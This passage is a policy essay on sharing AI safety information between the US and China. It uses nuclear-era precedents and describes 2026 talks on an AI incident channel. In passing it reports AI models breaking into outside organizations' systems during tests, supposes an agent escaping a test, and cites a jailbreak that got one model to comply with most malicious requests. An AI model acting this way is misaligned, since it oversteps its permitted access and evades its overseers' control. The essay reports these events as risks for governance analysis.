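WANO's structure also made it easier for both blocs to accept. It had regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, so Soviet operators were founding members rather than guests in an American program. An earlier American proposal, the 1946 Baruch Plan, failed partly because it lacked such balance. It would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan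 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Chinese developers might see a pool run from Washington in the same way.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is an encouraging precedent, but its founders had advantages that AI developers lack. Chernobyl had already shown that one operator's accident could contaminate other countries and discredit the whole industry. Relations between the Soviet and Western blocs were improving. And utilities in Ohio and Ukraine didn't compete for customers, whereas American and Chinese AI developers do.

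### Locks for a rival's weapons

Governments have even considered helping rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorization. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for US weapons assigned to NATO (National Security Action Memorandum 160). That December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The United States had an interest in better Soviet locks because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

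The Americans revealed what the locks did but withheld the circuit designs, which might have helped an enemy bypass the locks or learn how US warheads were armed. The idea alone could have had a military effect, even though it didn't make Soviet weapons more accurate or powerful, because a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons among more units or keep them readier to fire. Similarly, Stafford and colleagues found, in a model that Hatz reviews, that investing in AI safety can increase the total risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

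The United States later shared more with Russia than with China. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it gave Russia armored blankets to protect warheads in transit, safer railcars, and containers for nuclear material. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange in 1994 on subjects such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material. But the Clinton administration declined to help China with permissive action links, and the exchange collapsed around 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

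The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared such cases in a 2024 study. As Hatz summarizes it, the outcome depends largely on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A rival's engineers can use a simple idea after hearing it in a speech. With a more complex technology, engineers from both countries have to work together, and each side risks exposing sensitive information.

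Civil cooperation can also help a rival more than intended. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China's nuclear industry owes much of its success to systematically acquiring foreign technology, including through legal trade. This example involves whole reactors rather than safety advice, but the two can be hard to separate when engineers work together for years.

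Civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A power station is a different machine from a bomb, but the same AI model can write a company's software or attack an enemy's network. Hatz lists this generality among the common objections to nuclear comparisons, along with the difficulty of detecting AI work and the role of private companies. States would have to decide what to share by the kind of information, because they can't separate civil AI systems from military ones.

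### What the two governments have put in writing

US and Chinese officials discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol for keeping criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead of China. The two sides signed no agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

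The United States and China made more progress in September with a narrower subject. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system on September 20, in talks that left out export controls on chips. Within a week, both governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical on these points, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

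Officials described other areas of agreement around the November summit in Shenzhen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers Bessent's plans for the summit, and *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) includes Trump's remarks. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports Bessent's comments afterwards.

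| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | In both governments' written statements from September |
| A channel for AI incidents | In the same statements |
| Exchanging best practices for testing models before release | Expected by Bessent in a speech on November 10 |
| Joint guardrails | Endorsed by Trump, who gave no details |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Described by Bessent on television on November 20 |

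Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The incident channel is the firmest of these commitments, but it is vague by Cold War standards. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war, so an officer could tell roughly which events counted. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an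 alert.

Over the summer, several American models broke into the systems of outside organizations during tests. If one had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing could have mistaken it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning through the channel might prevent retaliation, but Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government caught spying could also blame a runaway AI.

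The US government would also have to learn of the incident from the company before it could pass on a warning. OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and no federal law clearly required it to report such an event. The other government would then have to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

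### Which information could cross?

Earlier, sharing a fix paid if d × L, the expected benefit to the sharer of preventing a rival's accident, was greater than C, the value of the lead it gave up. Between states there is also M, the military or intelligence value of the information to the other side:

d × L > C + M.

L may be larger for a government than for a company, because a government should count the harm to all its citizens. Suppose a fix would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident at a Chinese developer by 1 percentage point, and such an accident would cost Americans $200 billion. The fix would then be worth $2 billion a year to the United States. If the fix were a sentence about checking a test machine's internet connection, C and M would be close to zero.

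| Information | Use to the other side besides safety | Could it cross? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a test setup | Almost none | Yes, by publication |
| News that an agent has reached a foreign system | Evidence of what the agent can do | Yes, between governments |
| General methods for testing or supervising models | Some help in building more capable agents | Mostly |
| A working jailbreak | A way to misuse the model until its developer blocks it | Only after a fix |
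| Detailed results of hacking or weapons tests | A guide to what a model can do and how to get it to do it | At most as a summary |
| Full transcripts and training methods | Material for building a stronger model | No |

The information that could cross most easily, such as lessons about test setups, also tends to stay useful longest.

Sharing vulnerabilities is especially hard because companies can't promise that their governments won't see them. Since September 2021, China has required technology companies to report security flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours. Attacks on one AI model often work on others. If the pool helped a Chinese developer find a flaw in its own model, American models might have the same flaw, and Chinese officials could know about it before anyone fixed it. Chinese companies could reasonably have similar doubts about American agencies.

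Chinese developers have joined American ones in less sensitive arrangements. In May 2024 Zhipu AI signed the same safety commitments in Seoul as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks, but they did not have to exchange any records.

### Would an American pool still reduce risk?

A pool that leaves out Chinese developers can still prevent accidents among its members. Suppose American developers account for 70% of the world's risk of a serious AI accident, and their pool cuts that risk by 30%. The total risk then falls by 21%, even if nothing changes in China. The benefit would be smaller if the pool's safeguards slowed its members down and Chinese developers took some of their customers.

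Misuse is different because attackers can choose their model. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. An attacker can strip the safeguards from such a model and keep using it after its developer has found a problem. If American developers block a dangerous use, an attacker can wait until an open model is capable enough. If the gap is six months, the block delays the attacker by about that long.

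That delay has value if defenders use it. Suppose the pool finds that new models can exploit a common type of software flaw, and takes two months to warn the companies that run the software. Those companies would have four months left to repair it before an open model could exploit the flaw too. The repairs would protect them against every model, including Chinese ones. An American pool might therefore reduce misuse more by warning potential victims than by improving refusals in its members' models.

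The absence of Chinese developers also leaves a smaller gap in the pool's knowledge than it would in aviation or nuclear power, because American engineers can download and test Chinese open-weight models, which they could not do with a Soviet reactor. CAISI, the US government's testing center, tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8%. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, but other researchers can download the same DeepSeek model and check the result.

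American companies that run Chinese models could also give a pool records of how those models fail in ordinary use. Companies elsewhere may soon have many such records too, because Beijing is trying to win over other countries with open-source AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Outsiders still can't download a Chinese company's unreleased models or read the transcripts of its internal tests. The most serious known incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, and outsiders learned the details because American and British organizations published them. If an agent escaped from a test in China and harmed nobody abroad, the members of an American pool probably wouldn't learn about it unless the Chinese developer or government chose to tell someone.
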